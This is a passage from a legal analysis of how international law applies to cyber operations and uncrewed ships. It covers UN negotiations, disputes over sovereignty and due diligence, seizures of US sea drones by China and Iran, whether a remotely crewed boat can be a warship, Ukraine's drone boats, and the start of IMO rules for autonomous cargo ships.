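The dispute over espionage depends on whether sovereignty forbids intruding into foreign networks, because that determines what each side must prove. If nothing in international law forbids such intrusions, Schmitt does not need to show that states accept espionage. Anyone who calls it unlawful must prove a prohibition, and scattered protests are not enough to establish one. But if sovereignty already forbids these intrusions, espionage needs an exception, and its defenders must show that states accept one. Secret practice and muted complaints are weak evidence of that acceptance.

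### The UN agrees that law applies

Meanwhile, governments were negotiating at the UN, where Russia had put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. Small groups of governmental experts did the work, and EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six of them from 2004 onwards. According to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025), the first group ended without a report, and the second made recommendations in 2010 on dialogue and on protecting critical infrastructure.

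The breakthrough came in 2013, when experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information and communications technology, though not on how it applies. The group that met from 2016 to 2017 tried to go further but ended without agreement, largely because its members disagreed over whether to mention self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's expert objected that mentioning them would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war.

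The General Assembly then set up two rival processes, one favoured by the United States and the other by Russia. *On the shelf but close at hand* points out that the two proposals had 36 and 31 sponsors and that both still endorsed the baseline that international law applies, so the 2013 formula survived the split in the negotiations.

The last expert group reported in 2021 and attached papers in which its members explained their own legal views. The UN document that collects these papers describes this as an iterative process in which states form and exchange national views, and suggests that knowing each other's positions may make states more predictable even where they differ. A working group open to every UN member took over the subject in 2021. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) traces its debates on how international law applies to state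 conduct. Delegates at its December 2024 session broadly agreed that the law applies but disagreed about whether to negotiate a new treaty, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, regards the agreement on a permanent mechanism as a major outcome. Many governments were disappointed by the report's treatment of international law. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states in July 2026, regretted that the report had not kept explicit language on international humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians and others in war. Brazil observed that consensus reports reflect the debates less on international law than on any other subject in the mandate.

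Consensus reports are imperfect evidence of what states think. Any one government can block a sentence, so an omission may reflect a single objection, and the sentences that remain may be vague enough for each government to interpret differently.

The permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has started slowly. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the March 2026 session ended without an agreed agenda after Iran and Russia asked for changes. At the first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July, Russia stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Global Partners Digital (2026) lists the first meetings of the mechanism's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. The mechanism is due for review in 2030.

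Russia and Iran relied in July on the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025. Iran argued that if existing law had been enough, states would not have needed to negotiate a convention. But the convention is mainly about prosecuting criminals and helping foreign police, and states can want better cooperation against fraud while still thinking the rules on their own conduct are complete. South Korea and Ukraine opposed new binding rules, and Brazil saw no contradiction between applying the present law and adding to it later.

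### Is sovereignty a rule?

The published positions disagree in most detail about operations that do not amount to force. International law forbids a state to intervene in another state's affairs, but only where the intervention coerces the other state on something that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as how to run an election. A hacker who copies files, plants malware in a power company or knocks out a few servers may not be coercing anyone. If sovereignty is a rule in its own right, those acts can still be unlawful, and the victim state may take countermeasures. Most of them are unfriendly but legal if sovereignty is only a principle behind other rules.

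The International Court of Justice has treated sovereignty as a binding rule outside cyberspace. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), it held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters, and in *Nicaragua* (1986) it held that American overflights had violated Nicaragua's. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, two lawyers with long careers at the US Defense Department, argued in a 2017 article that sovereignty matters but does not work as one uniform rule. States apply it strictly in the air, allow foreign ships through their territorial sea and do not claim it in outer space. Corn and Taylor concluded that nobody could know what sovereignty forbids in cyberspace until states had decided. Schmitt and Liis Vihul, the manual's managing editor, answered that states and courts had long treated sovereignty as binding, and that the special regimes for the sea and space adjust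 the rule without abolishing it.

In November 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on computers in another country do not always violate international law. He said that states would ultimately resolve when such operations violate sovereignty through their practice and opinio juris. In January 2017 the Defense Department's general counsel issued a memorandum that gave sovereignty much less weight than the department's 1999 assessment had.

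Britain went further in May 2018, when Jeremy Wright, the attorney general, said in a speech that he could not derive from the general principle of sovereignty a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. The government's position was that there is "no such rule as a matter of current international law". Three months earlier a British minister had blamed Russia for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine across the world, and said the attack showed "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". One can reconcile the two statements by treating the minister's as political language, which is a good reason not to count every mention of sovereignty after an attack as opinio juris.

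France and the Netherlands took the opposite view in 2019. The French armed forces ministry said that a state breaches French sovereignty if it attacks French computer systems or produces effects on French territory by digital means. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that respect for sovereignty is an obligation in its own right. In the Dutch view, a cyber operation can breach that obligation by infringing another state's territorial integrity or interfering with functions that belong to its government. The Dutch admitted that the exact limits were not clear.

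The American position stayed between these. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, said that state practice was not widespread and consistent enough to show a general ban on operations in foreign networks. He also argued that states could not have settled on a view that all such operations are unlawful, because many intrusions had become public without states objecting in legal terms. This use of silence is more careful than inferring a right to intrude, because it shows at most that no complete prohibition exists. But the argument is weaker where victims did not know who had attacked them.

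In 2024 the African Union adopted a common position that is stricter than the Dutch one. It treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer infrastructure in another as unlawful, however little damage it does. Taken literally, that covers much ordinary espionage. The European Union's common understanding, from the same year, also holds that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty. The EU describes it as a non-exhaustive set of legal elements, and it leaves room for members to differ. *A legal map of cyberspace* finds both common ground and divergences in the positions that EU states had published by April 2024.

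New Zealand took a middle position in its 2020 paper. It accepted a standalone rule of territorial sovereignty in cyberspace but considered that more state practice was needed to settle the rule's boundaries. South Korea and Thailand published their first national positions in 2025. At the UN in July 2026, both reaffirmed that international law applies, but neither specified how much interference breaches sovereignty. Costa Rica was more specific, saying that an operation can be legally significant when it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions.

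Britain's statement at the same session listed the subjects on which it had published detailed views, including intervention, countermeasures and the use of force, but not sovereignty. Few governments have joined Britain in denying outright that sovereignty is a rule, and two regional documents now favour the rule. But the United States and Britain are among the most active states in foreign networks, and their doubts count heavily against a claim that practice is general, although the targeted states are specially affected too.

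Cyber incidents have done less than governments' position papers to settle whether a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty. In September 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran after a cyberattack disabled its government services. The reaction was unusually strong, but a state may end diplomatic relations for any reason, so the act alone is not evidence that Albania thought Iran had violated its sovereignty. Countermeasures that a state justified by a breach of sovereignty would be much better evidence. Governments have mostly chosen sanctions, criminal charges and expulsions, which do not require them to prove a breach.

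### Due diligence online

A victim state that cannot show that a government ordered an attack sometimes claims instead that the state where the attack came from did too little to stop it. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The Tallinn experts turned this into a duty to take all feasible measures against cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have serious harmful consequences for it. If the duty exists, the victim can demand action from the host state, and take countermeasures against it, without first proving who sent the hackers.

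UN experts included a similar expectation in a list of voluntary norms in 2015. Britain later cited this as evidence against a legal duty, arguing that states would be unlikely to call something non-binding if they already thought it was law. New Zealand was not convinced in 2020 that a cyber-specific duty had formed, and Israel has also been sceptical. Britain's inference is reasonable but not compelling. Several of the voluntary norms overlap with established law, and diplomats may have accepted the word "voluntary" because states would not have agreed to anything stronger.

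France, the Netherlands, Estonia and the EU treat due diligence as an obligation, and African states largely do too. CCDCOE's *Applicability of international law* quotes the African Union affirming an obligation "to combat malicious and criminal cyber operations by non-State actors". In July 2026 South Africa said that a state told of harmful activity from its territory must take reasonable steps, and Mauritius named due diligence among its priorities.

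Many poorer countries accept this duty even though it costs money to perform, evidently because they care more about protection from attacks from abroad. The practical problem is deciding what each state can reasonably be expected to do. Colombia wants the obligation to apply equally to all states, whatever their level of technological development, with help for those that cannot detect misuse of their networks. Without that help, a government with only a few specialists would have to meet the same demand as one with thousands.

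### Who has published, and what a position is worth

The figure of more than 100 states comes from the EU, and Estonia and Ireland repeated it at the UN in July 2026. It includes states that have signed up only to a regional document. The African Union has 55 members, one of which, the Sahrawi Republic, is not in the UN, and the EU has 27, so their two documents account for roughly four-fifths of the total. Most of the remaining states, some twenty or more, have published their own positions. They include Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand in Asia and the Pacific, Brazil, Costa Rica and Cuba in Latin America, Iran and Israel in the Middle East, and Britain, Canada, Norway, Switzerland and the United States.

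Common positions thus formally cover all of Africa and the EU, while many states in Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific have published nothing. The African common position is good evidence that none of the 55 member governments objected strongly enough to stop it, but weaker evidence that each of them examined every paragraph. Speaking for the African Group in July, Nigeria said that stating a legal position remains "the sovereign prerogative of each state". South Africa described its own position as still developing, and Mauritius had drafted one that was awaiting approval.

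Several bodies help governments write their national positions. *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), collects the experience of states that have published one, and presents these positions as a way to be transparent at home and abroad. In 2025 scholars at the University of Exeter published a handbook on writing them with the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries and the CCDCOE. Britain recommended it to other delegations that July, and complained that objections had kept the Exeter scholars out of the meeting.

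A national position does not bind other states and seldom creates a new obligation for the state that issues it. It serves mainly as legal evidence. A paper that explains what a government thinks a customary rule requires helps to show opinio juris, and as an official statement it can also count as practice. Counting it as both invites the objection Mendelson raised against counting UN resolutions twice. A paper that interprets the UN Charter is instead evidence of how one party understands a treaty. Governments also remain free to change their positions. Estonia is revising its 2019 position for the third time, and Mauritius calls its draft a living document.

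Silence from the rest is hard to interpret. Kiribati told the July session that it had a delegation of three, and that the official who would draft its national position was in the room and also responsible for everything else. It called this shortage of staff "the arithmetic behind a great many of the empty chairs". Kiribati's lack of a published position is therefore weak evidence that it consents to another state's theory. Kiribati and other Pacific states oppose starting treaty negotiations before they have lawyers to take part in them.

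### Carrying old rules over to new facts

Even a large number of published positions may not be enough if custom depends on what states have done with the technology in question. Israel makes this argument most directly. It accepts that existing law, including the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict, applies to cyberspace. But at the July session it said nobody should presume that rules from physical domains apply to cyberspace in the same way, particularly where the supporting practice or opinio juris relates to a specific domain. Data moves through several countries at once and over equipment that companies own. Israel said states deliberated at length to work out separate rules for the sea, aviation and outer space, and should take the same care with cyberspace.

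The opposing view is that states deliberately made the basic rules general. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that the Charter's provisions on force apply regardless of the weapon used, and that humanitarian law covers future weapons as well as past ones. Neither conclusion depended on first collecting examples of nuclear war. Ireland took this line in July when it called the application of international law in cyberspace "an objective legal fact". On this view, a national position explains how a rule that already covers the new case applies to it, rather than extending the rule.

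Each side is right about some of the rules. The ban on force is in a treaty and refers to force of any kind, so interpreters can apply it to software by asking what its words mean and what the parties have since agreed. Israel's objection is therefore weak against this rule, but it is much stronger against sovereignty and due diligence, which come from custom. Sovereignty has different consequences in the air, at sea and in orbit, so the general concept is not enough to determine what a state may do in a foreign server. States have to specify that themselves. They have started to do so in writing, but so far they have seldom acted on these positions and openly justified their conduct in the same terms.

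Some governments have broader objections to how existing law applies to cyberspace. Russia told the July session that cyberspace's unique features rule out "automatic and full application" of existing norms. Venezuela and Cuba also rejected automatic application, and Cuba argued that a cyber operation is not an armed attack because it lacks the physical characteristics of one. Ukraine, by contrast, said the right of self-defence applies whatever means an attacker uses. China accepts the UN Charter's principles but urged more caution about humanitarian law. An earlier EU Cyber Direct study describes a Chinese "reluctance to crystallise" exactly how existing law governs cyberspace.

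The 2013 formula has lasted for more than a decade, partly because governments can accept it and still disagree on almost every threshold. New Zealand gave an example at the July session. States agree that coercive cyber operations violate the rule on intervention, but they have not settled when an operation becomes coercive.

If someone flooded Estonia's websites with traffic, as in 2007, France could call it a breach of sovereignty once it had traced the attack to a state. Britain would ask whether the attackers had coerced the Estonian government. The African Union's strict rule may not cover such an attack, because the rule is about unauthorised access and a flood of traffic blocks a website without entering it.

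## Uncrewed naval vessels, 2016 to 2026: ship, warship or weapon

Unlike a cyber operation, a warship has a treaty definition. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) defines it as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries the external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

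A boat with nobody aboard seems to fail the last condition, but the United States now maintains that the crew can be on shore. China and Iran have taken American sea drones out of the water, and Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with its own, but these incidents have produced surprisingly little argument about the legal status of sea drones.

### A rule against privateers

The crew requirement was a response to privateering, not automation. For centuries governments licensed private shipowners, known as privateers, to attack enemy trade in wartime. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished privateering, but a government could still revive something like it by arming merchant ships and calling them part of its navy.

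Hague Convention VII of 1907 set the conditions under which these converted merchant ships became warships. According to *From technology to law*, a recent journal article on sea drones, such a ship had to be under state authority, carry external marks, follow a command structure and have a disciplined crew. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas combined these conditions into a single definition, which the 1982 convention repeats with small changes.

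### What the category decides

In peacetime, whether a naval drone is a ship matters more than whether it is a warship. Only ships have the right of innocent passage, meaning continuous and peaceful transit through another state's territorial sea. Warship status adds less, because other government ships on non-commercial service have practically the same immunity, as Schmitt and Goddard (2017) point out in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*. If these ships are clearly marked and their government authorises them, they may also seize pirate ships and pursue offenders onto the high seas.

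The difference is larger in war, because only warships have "belligerent rights", which include attacking the enemy, stopping and searching merchant ships, capturing them and enforcing a blockade.

| | Warship | Other government ship | Weapon or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from seizure in peacetime | Yes | Yes, on non-commercial service | Arguable, as state property |
| Innocent passage | Yes, though some dispute it | Yes | None of its own |
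| Belligerent rights | Yes | No | None of its own, but armed forces may attack with it |
| Liability to attack in war | At any time | If it serves the enemy's military effort | If it serves the enemy's military effort |

Armed forces may still use a drone that is only a weapon wherever they could lawfully use a torpedo or a mine. A warship may also send out drones to help it exercise its own rights, for example to inspect the hull of a ship it has stopped. Schmitt and Goddard compare this to launching a small boat with a boarding party, as long as the warship really remains in control. A ship in innocent passage may not do this, because the rules of passage forbid it to launch any military device.

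The category also affects what the owner may do after losing a drone. *From technology to law* argues that violence against a warship could amount to an armed attack and justify self-defence, while violence against a weapon would not in itself. But the doubts about whether shooting down the Global Hawk was an armed attack would apply equally to an empty warship.

### The glider off Subic Bay

On 15 December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, an unarmed American survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk) reports that a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of them. The American crew radioed to ask for it back. According to Michigan Public (2016), the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages but ignored the request and left, announcing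 that they were returning to normal operations.

The United States formally protested. The Pentagon's press secretary called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded its return, but he did not call it a warship. Even the *Bowditch* was not a warship, since American ships with the prefix USNS are naval auxiliaries with civilian crews.

Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016) reports the Chinese defence ministry's explanation for the seizure. The ministry said that the Chinese crew had found an "unidentified device", examined it to keep it from endangering passing ships, and only then learned that it was American. That is hard to reconcile with the American version, in which the survey ship was close by and its crew was asking for the glider.

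The ministry also demanded that the United States stop its military surveys "within Chinese waters". *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017), a note in the American Journal of International Law, places the seizure outside the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims in the South China Sea. It finds that no Chinese statement about the seizure asserted jurisdiction over those waters, although the ministry's demand sounds like such a claim. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman did not answer a journalist who asked whether the drone had been spying, and said to ask the US military.

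A Chinese naval vessel handed the glider to an American destroyer five days after the seizure, near where the rescue ship had taken it. China dated the handover to midday on 20 December and the Pentagon to 19 December, probably because it was still the previous evening in Washington. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) again called the seizure unlawful and claimed immunity for the glider. China's defence ministry, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *China Returns Drone*, attributed the handover to "friendly consultations".

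China's return of the glider settled no rule because China never explained it in legal terms. China may have accepted that the glider was immune, but it may equally have been returning lost property to an identified owner or ending a quarrel that was no longer worth having. China also did not argue that a craft without a crew has no immunity, so other governments had no such claim to accept or reject. Because the United States protested, no one could treat the seizure as a precedent it had accepted through silence.

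Lawyers drew firmer conclusions than the two governments did. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), who both teach at the US Naval War College, argued in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* that the glider was a vessel, since the treaties on dumping waste and preventing collisions define "vessel" very broadly. Schmitt and Goddard were more doubtful. A broad definition in a pollution treaty does not establish what "ship" means elsewhere, because there is good reason for such a treaty to cover anything that floats. The 1982 convention does not define "ship", and article 94 requires each ship to have a qualified master and a suitable crew, which suggests that the drafters had crewed ships in mind.

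Both pairs of authors thought the glider could be immune anyway. Kraska and Pedrozo relied on its exclusive use for government, non-commercial service, while Schmitt and Goddard relied on the general immunity of state property, which they call well established "if poorly understood". If they are right, calling the glider a "vessel" added little to the American demand for its return, though vessel status would matter a great deal for a drone passing through another state's territorial sea.

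Germany's navy took a narrower view of immunity in its 2002 manual. According to Schmitt and Goddard, the manual treats a sea drone as immune to the extent that a ship with immunity controls it. This rule might well cover a glider working with a nearby survey ship, but it would not cover a drone that sails for months while supervised from an office on land.

### Iran and the Saildrones

In 2022 the US Fifth Fleet, based in Bahrain, was using the Saildrone Explorer, an uncrewed surface craft about seven metres long. It runs on wind and solar power and carries cameras and other sensors to monitor its surroundings. It usually navigates by itself, with data links to the fleet's headquarters and to the manufacturer in California.

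Late on 29 August, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards began towing an uncrewed American vessel in the Persian Gulf. According to The Iran Primer, the ship released it after four hours, when an American warship and a helicopter had approached. On 1 September the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* lifted two more out of the Red Sea, and its sailors covered them with a tarpaulin. Two American destroyers arrived, and Iran released the drones the next morning. Janes describes Iranian television footage of sailors pushing them over the side. The drones' cameras were missing, but an American official could not say whether the Iranians had removed them.

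Like China, Iran said it had acted for safety. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Seizures Raise Questions About Unmanned Maritime Operations* reports Iran's claim that the first drone had lost its navigation link and drifted into a busy shipping lane. Iranian media said the *Jamaran* had repeatedly found the other two in shipping lanes and had warned their operator. NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) contradicted this, saying the two drones were at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane and had operated in the area for more than 200 days without incident.

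The United States also made a legal claim, describing the first drone as a sovereign "U.S. vessel" exercising freedom of navigation. The general in charge of American forces in the region called Iran's conduct illegal. The wording was close to that of 2016, so the American position on immunity has been consistent.

Iran's highest-ranking general, Mohammad Bagheri, then announced that the country's naval ships had orders not to "tolerate" foreign uncrewed craft in their path. This was the closest either China or Iran came to a general position on such craft in these two disputes. But it was an order to Iran's own ships, and the reported warning included no legal argument.

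In the South China Morning Post's *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels*, maritime policy analyst Mark Valencia argued on Iran's behalf that mariners have a customary duty to remove hazards to navigation. He added that the first drone may have been in Iran's exclusive economic zone, the area within 200 nautical miles of its coast where it controls the resources. The 1982 convention requires the coastal state's consent for research equipment there, and Iran, like India, Malaysia and Thailand, restricts foreign military activity in its zone. Valencia admitted that neither Iran nor the United States has joined the convention.

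The arguments about Iran's zone, even if they hold in the Persian Gulf, cannot justify a seizure in the Red Sea, far from Iran's coast. The hazard argument applies anywhere, but it does not depend on whether a craft has a crew, and it gives no reason to keep the craft once its owner arrives. The Washington Institute thinks Iran may have seen the *Bowditch* incident as a precedent. The incident was a useful model in any case, because a navy could examine an American drone, cite safety and return it without defending a legal position.

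### A crew on shore

In March 2022, a few months before the Saildrone incidents, the United States had published a much broader claim in the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard issue jointly. The 2007 edition had called sea drones immune "craft". The 2022 edition says, "Warships may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated."

The Handbook divides the navy's sea drones into three groups. All are sovereign American property and immune from foreign jurisdiction. Those the navy flags as ships also have navigational rights, including innocent passage. The navy may designate a drone as a USS, and so as a warship, if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it, "by remote or other means". Such a drone could in principle enforce a blockade.

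The Handbook requires military commanders and personnel to direct every exercise of belligerent rights, whatever the platform. A boat that sailors steer from a control room fits this requirement fairly well, but one that selects and attacks targets without supervision does not. *From technology to law* accepts that an officer can command a vessel remotely, but argues that an AI system cannot be the commanding officer because only a person can hold a commission.

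The disagreement over remotely controlled boats is about the meaning of "manned". Schmitt and Goddard thought that, on a plain reading, a vessel with nobody aboard is not manned. Their article, *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), states that uncrewed systems "cannot be warships" as the law stands, although its abstract says only that they are unlikely to qualify. Schmitt and Goddard accepted that the criteria might become less strict over time. Kraska and Pedrozo had also conceded in 2016 that underwater drones were not warships, because no crew manned them.

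*From technology to law* relies more on history. It argues that the negotiators included the crew requirement to separate state vessels from privateers, and concludes that people must be physically on board. But this history supports the American position at least as much. The danger in 1907 was that private adventurers would fight under a navy's flag, and naval operators on shore are under the same discipline as sailors on deck. If the rule is meant to ensure that those who fight at sea answer to a government, a remote crew can satisfy it.

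The Handbook's definition of a military aircraft creates a difficulty for the American reading. It covers aircraft "controlled, manned, or preprogrammed" by a disciplined crew, which implies that manning an aircraft differs from controlling it, and Article 29 uses only "manned". One can reply that whoever wrote the aircraft definition already knew about drones, whereas the negotiators of 1907 had no reason to choose between a crew on board and a crew elsewhere. The American reading is therefore arguable for a boat under continuous remote control. It is much weaker for a glider following a pre-programmed route, because nobody is manning it, even remotely.

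Even a vessel with people on board may not qualify as a warship. Lawfare notes that the American test vessels *Ranger* and *Mariner* reportedly had a civilian master mariner on the bridge. The Handbook allows civilians in a warship's crew, but article 29 requires a commissioned officer in command.

### Who has followed the United States

Schmitt and Goddard predicted in 2017 that other states would probably follow the American position on navigational rights. They were partly right about states treating sea drones as ships, but there is far less support for treating them as warships.

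Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School compared the United States with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (2025). They found that all five treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some situations. Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft in 2021 alone. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian federal court held that a craft can be a vessel with no crew on board. Fletcher and colleagues still concluded that there was too little common practice to support a definition in customary law.

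Their evidence also comes largely from civilian regulators, who are responsible for making small craft safe and are developing separate crew rules for merchant ships. A registration certificate from such a regulator is decent evidence that a state regards the craft as a ship, but it is irrelevant to whether the craft may enforce a blockade.

Naval documents give the American claim less support. *From technology to law* reports that Australia's naval classification manual puts remote and autonomous systems among "naval vessels", a class that is wider than warships and includes vessels not designed for combat. In Britain, a member of parliament asked in 2026 what progress the government had made on classifying uncrewed surface vessels. The minister answered that "work continues" with the defence maritime regulator (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). That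 work concerns safety regulation, and the answer did not mention article 29.

The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2025) gives the clearest endorsement, agreeing that warships may be autonomous or have their crews ashore. But legal experts wrote it, not governments, and they included Kraska and Pedrozo. The Naval War College, which publishes the manual, also led the two-year revision of the Handbook, as the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) explains. The manual is therefore not a second state's view or a very independent opinion. Kraska's paper for a South Korean institute, *2022년 해군 작전법에 관한 지휘관 지침서와 무인자율주행함* (2022), presents the Handbook's treatment of autonomous vessels as reflecting existing law.

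Valencia (2022), in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, rejects that description and argues that declaring a drone a warship does not make it one. He accuses the United States of rewriting a convention it has refused to ratify, and wants it to negotiate with Russia and China instead. He also warns that many coastal states could pass laws against military drones in their own zones, and that a customary prohibition might develop from those laws despite American opposition.

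Because the United States is not a party to the 1982 convention, the Handbook is not subsequent practice under that treaty. It can still count as evidence of customary law, since states generally accept the convention's definition of a warship as custom. The United States has also ratified the 1958 convention, which has nearly the same definition but far fewer parties.

A Chinese research initiative published Valencia's article, and he holds a post at a Chinese institute, but the article is not a protest by China because only the Chinese government can make one.

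### Ukraine's sea drones

The largest body of practice comes from the Black Sea. Ukraine had few warships left after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so it turned to small drone boats full of explosives. In October 2022 they reportedly damaged a Russian frigate and a minesweeper at Sevastopol. In 2024 MAGURA V5 boats sank the corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov*. MAGURA boats have also shot down a Russian helicopter and a fighter jet.

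Ukraine usually calls these craft "naval drones", "maritime strike drones" or "weapons". *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine had classified them as warships or registered them as ships. According to the Newport Manual, Russia has also used explosive drone boats, and neither side has said whether it regards them as vessels, weapons or both.

Ukraine had little reason to decide whether its drone boats were ships, warships or weapons. A state at war may attack an enemy warship with something that is not itself a warship, such as a missile fired from shore. The additional rights of a warship would also be of limited use to a boat with nobody aboard, which can hardly search cargo or inspect a ship's papers. The sinkings show that drone boats are effective weapons, but they are not evidence of whether a warship can be manned remotely.

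The American position would be a problem for Ukraine if these boats were vessels. Valencia quotes a summary of the Handbook by Pedrozo and Cynthia Parmley, under which a sea drone that will take part in hostilities must be a designated warship or be launched from one. Ukraine launches its drones from the shore and, as far as anyone knows, has not designated them warships. The Newport Manual avoids this problem by classifying drones that are "remotely controlled, explosive-laden, expendable" as weapons.

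*From technology to law* objects, correctly, that article 29 does not mention expendability. An old destroyer that a navy deliberately rams into an enemy is still a warship. But expendability weakens a warship claim indirectly. A government that plans to blow up a boat on its first voyage is unlikely to flag it, mark it and appoint an officer to command it. Without those steps, the boat does not meet article 29's definition of a warship, even if remote operators count as its crew.

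Some drone boats are meant to return from their missions. In September 2026 Ukraine claimed the first destruction of one drone boat by another. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that the attacker used a machine gun. *The first USV duel* (Cazalet, 2026) treats the engagement with a Russian craft as the start of drone-on-drone warfare at sea. A boat that fires a gun and returns operates more like a patrol boat than a torpedo. If the Newport Manual's test depends on expendability, the same hull could be a weapon when it carries explosives and possibly a warship when it carries a gun.

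Ukraine's attacks on tankers drew more political reaction. In November 2025 its sea drones hit the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, two tankers linked to Russia's oil trade, off the Turkish coast. President Erdoğan of Turkey objected to the danger to shipping in his country's exclusive economic zone. Vladimir Putin called such attacks piracy while threatening retaliation, so his choice of word is poor evidence of a Russian legal position. Taken literally, it would imply that the boats were not state craft, since the 1982 convention limits piracy to acts by private ships or mutinous crews.

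Whether such an attack is lawful depends mainly on the tanker, and it can also depend on the location. The two rules involved apply regardless of the attacking craft's legal category. *Naval warfare* (Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, 2026), guidance from consultations that Egypt, Indonesia and the Red Cross co-chaired, restates the rule that nobody may attack a merchant vessel unless it has become a military objective. On location, *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port* (Schmitt and McLaughlin, 2026) concludes that Ukraine violated the law of neutrality when it sank the Russian warship *Merkury* in a Libyan port, and that an attack anywhere in Libya's territorial sea would also have violated it.

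The category matters more when a drone misses its target or loses contact with its operator. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss their target, and unanchored contact mines to do so within an hour of leaving their owner's control. *From technology to law* proposes similar rules for sea drones, including a one-hour limit after the operator loses control. These rules would be new law, but they address a real need. In 2026, a stray Ukrainian naval drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța.

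### How far practice had gone by late 2026

State practice was most developed on immunity. The United States claimed legal immunity for its naval drones in 2016 and 2022. China and Iran, the states best placed to contest the claim, returned the drones and defended their actions on other grounds. Neither argued that a naval drone loses its immunity because nobody is aboard. This strengthens the American claim, but two disputes do not establish a general practice, and neither state has accepted the claim. Germany's older manual also ties immunity to a controlling ship.

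Several states, most of them close American allies, now treat uncrewed craft as ships for some purposes. The states most likely to find foreign drones off their coasts are a different and much larger group. Until more of those states allow or refuse uncrewed craft innocent passage, the claim that such craft have this right rests mainly on the practice of their operators.

The United States was the only government that clearly supported the claim that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship. Any navy could have read the Handbook, and a government that disagrees would be wise to say so, but a general statement in a manual puts less pressure on other states to respond than an actual attempt to exercise a warship's rights. The Handbook was also less than five years old, and in *Gulf of Maine* a silence of about that length was too short to count as acceptance. If an uncrewed American vessel tried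 to stop a foreign merchant ship, the ship's flag state would have to take a position much sooner.

The seizures also did not test whether the United States would respect the immunity of other states' drones, because every captured drone was American. The Handbook extends the immunity that the United States claims for its own vessels to other states' equivalent vessels, so an American crew that found a Chinese glider near a US naval base would have to leave it in the water.

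## Autonomous cargo ships, 2018 to 2026: a voluntary code before binding rules

Merchant shipping has dealt with crewless ships more methodically than navies have. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for cargo ships that operate partly or wholly without people on board. Governments can apply the code and report the results, which the IMO plans to use to write binding rules that would take effect in 2032.

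### Treaties written for crews

Article 94 of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state to effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over ships that fly its flag. The state must also ensure that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications, and that the crew's qualifications and numbers are appropriate for the ship and its equipment. These provisions do not expressly require anyone to be on board. One can even argue that the appropriate number of crew is zero if the equipment does all the work, but this argument does not extend to the master, because every ship must be in somebody's charge.

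The IMO's own treaties are a bigger obstacle. According to the preamble to the new code, the organization wrote its existing rules on the assumption that every ship would have a minimum crew on board. Under the 1978 convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, for example, the officer on watch must be physically on the bridge or in a "directly associated location" such as the chartroom. Such rules do not stop a crewless vessel from being a ship, but it may break the law whenever it sails.

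### From a review of the rules to a code

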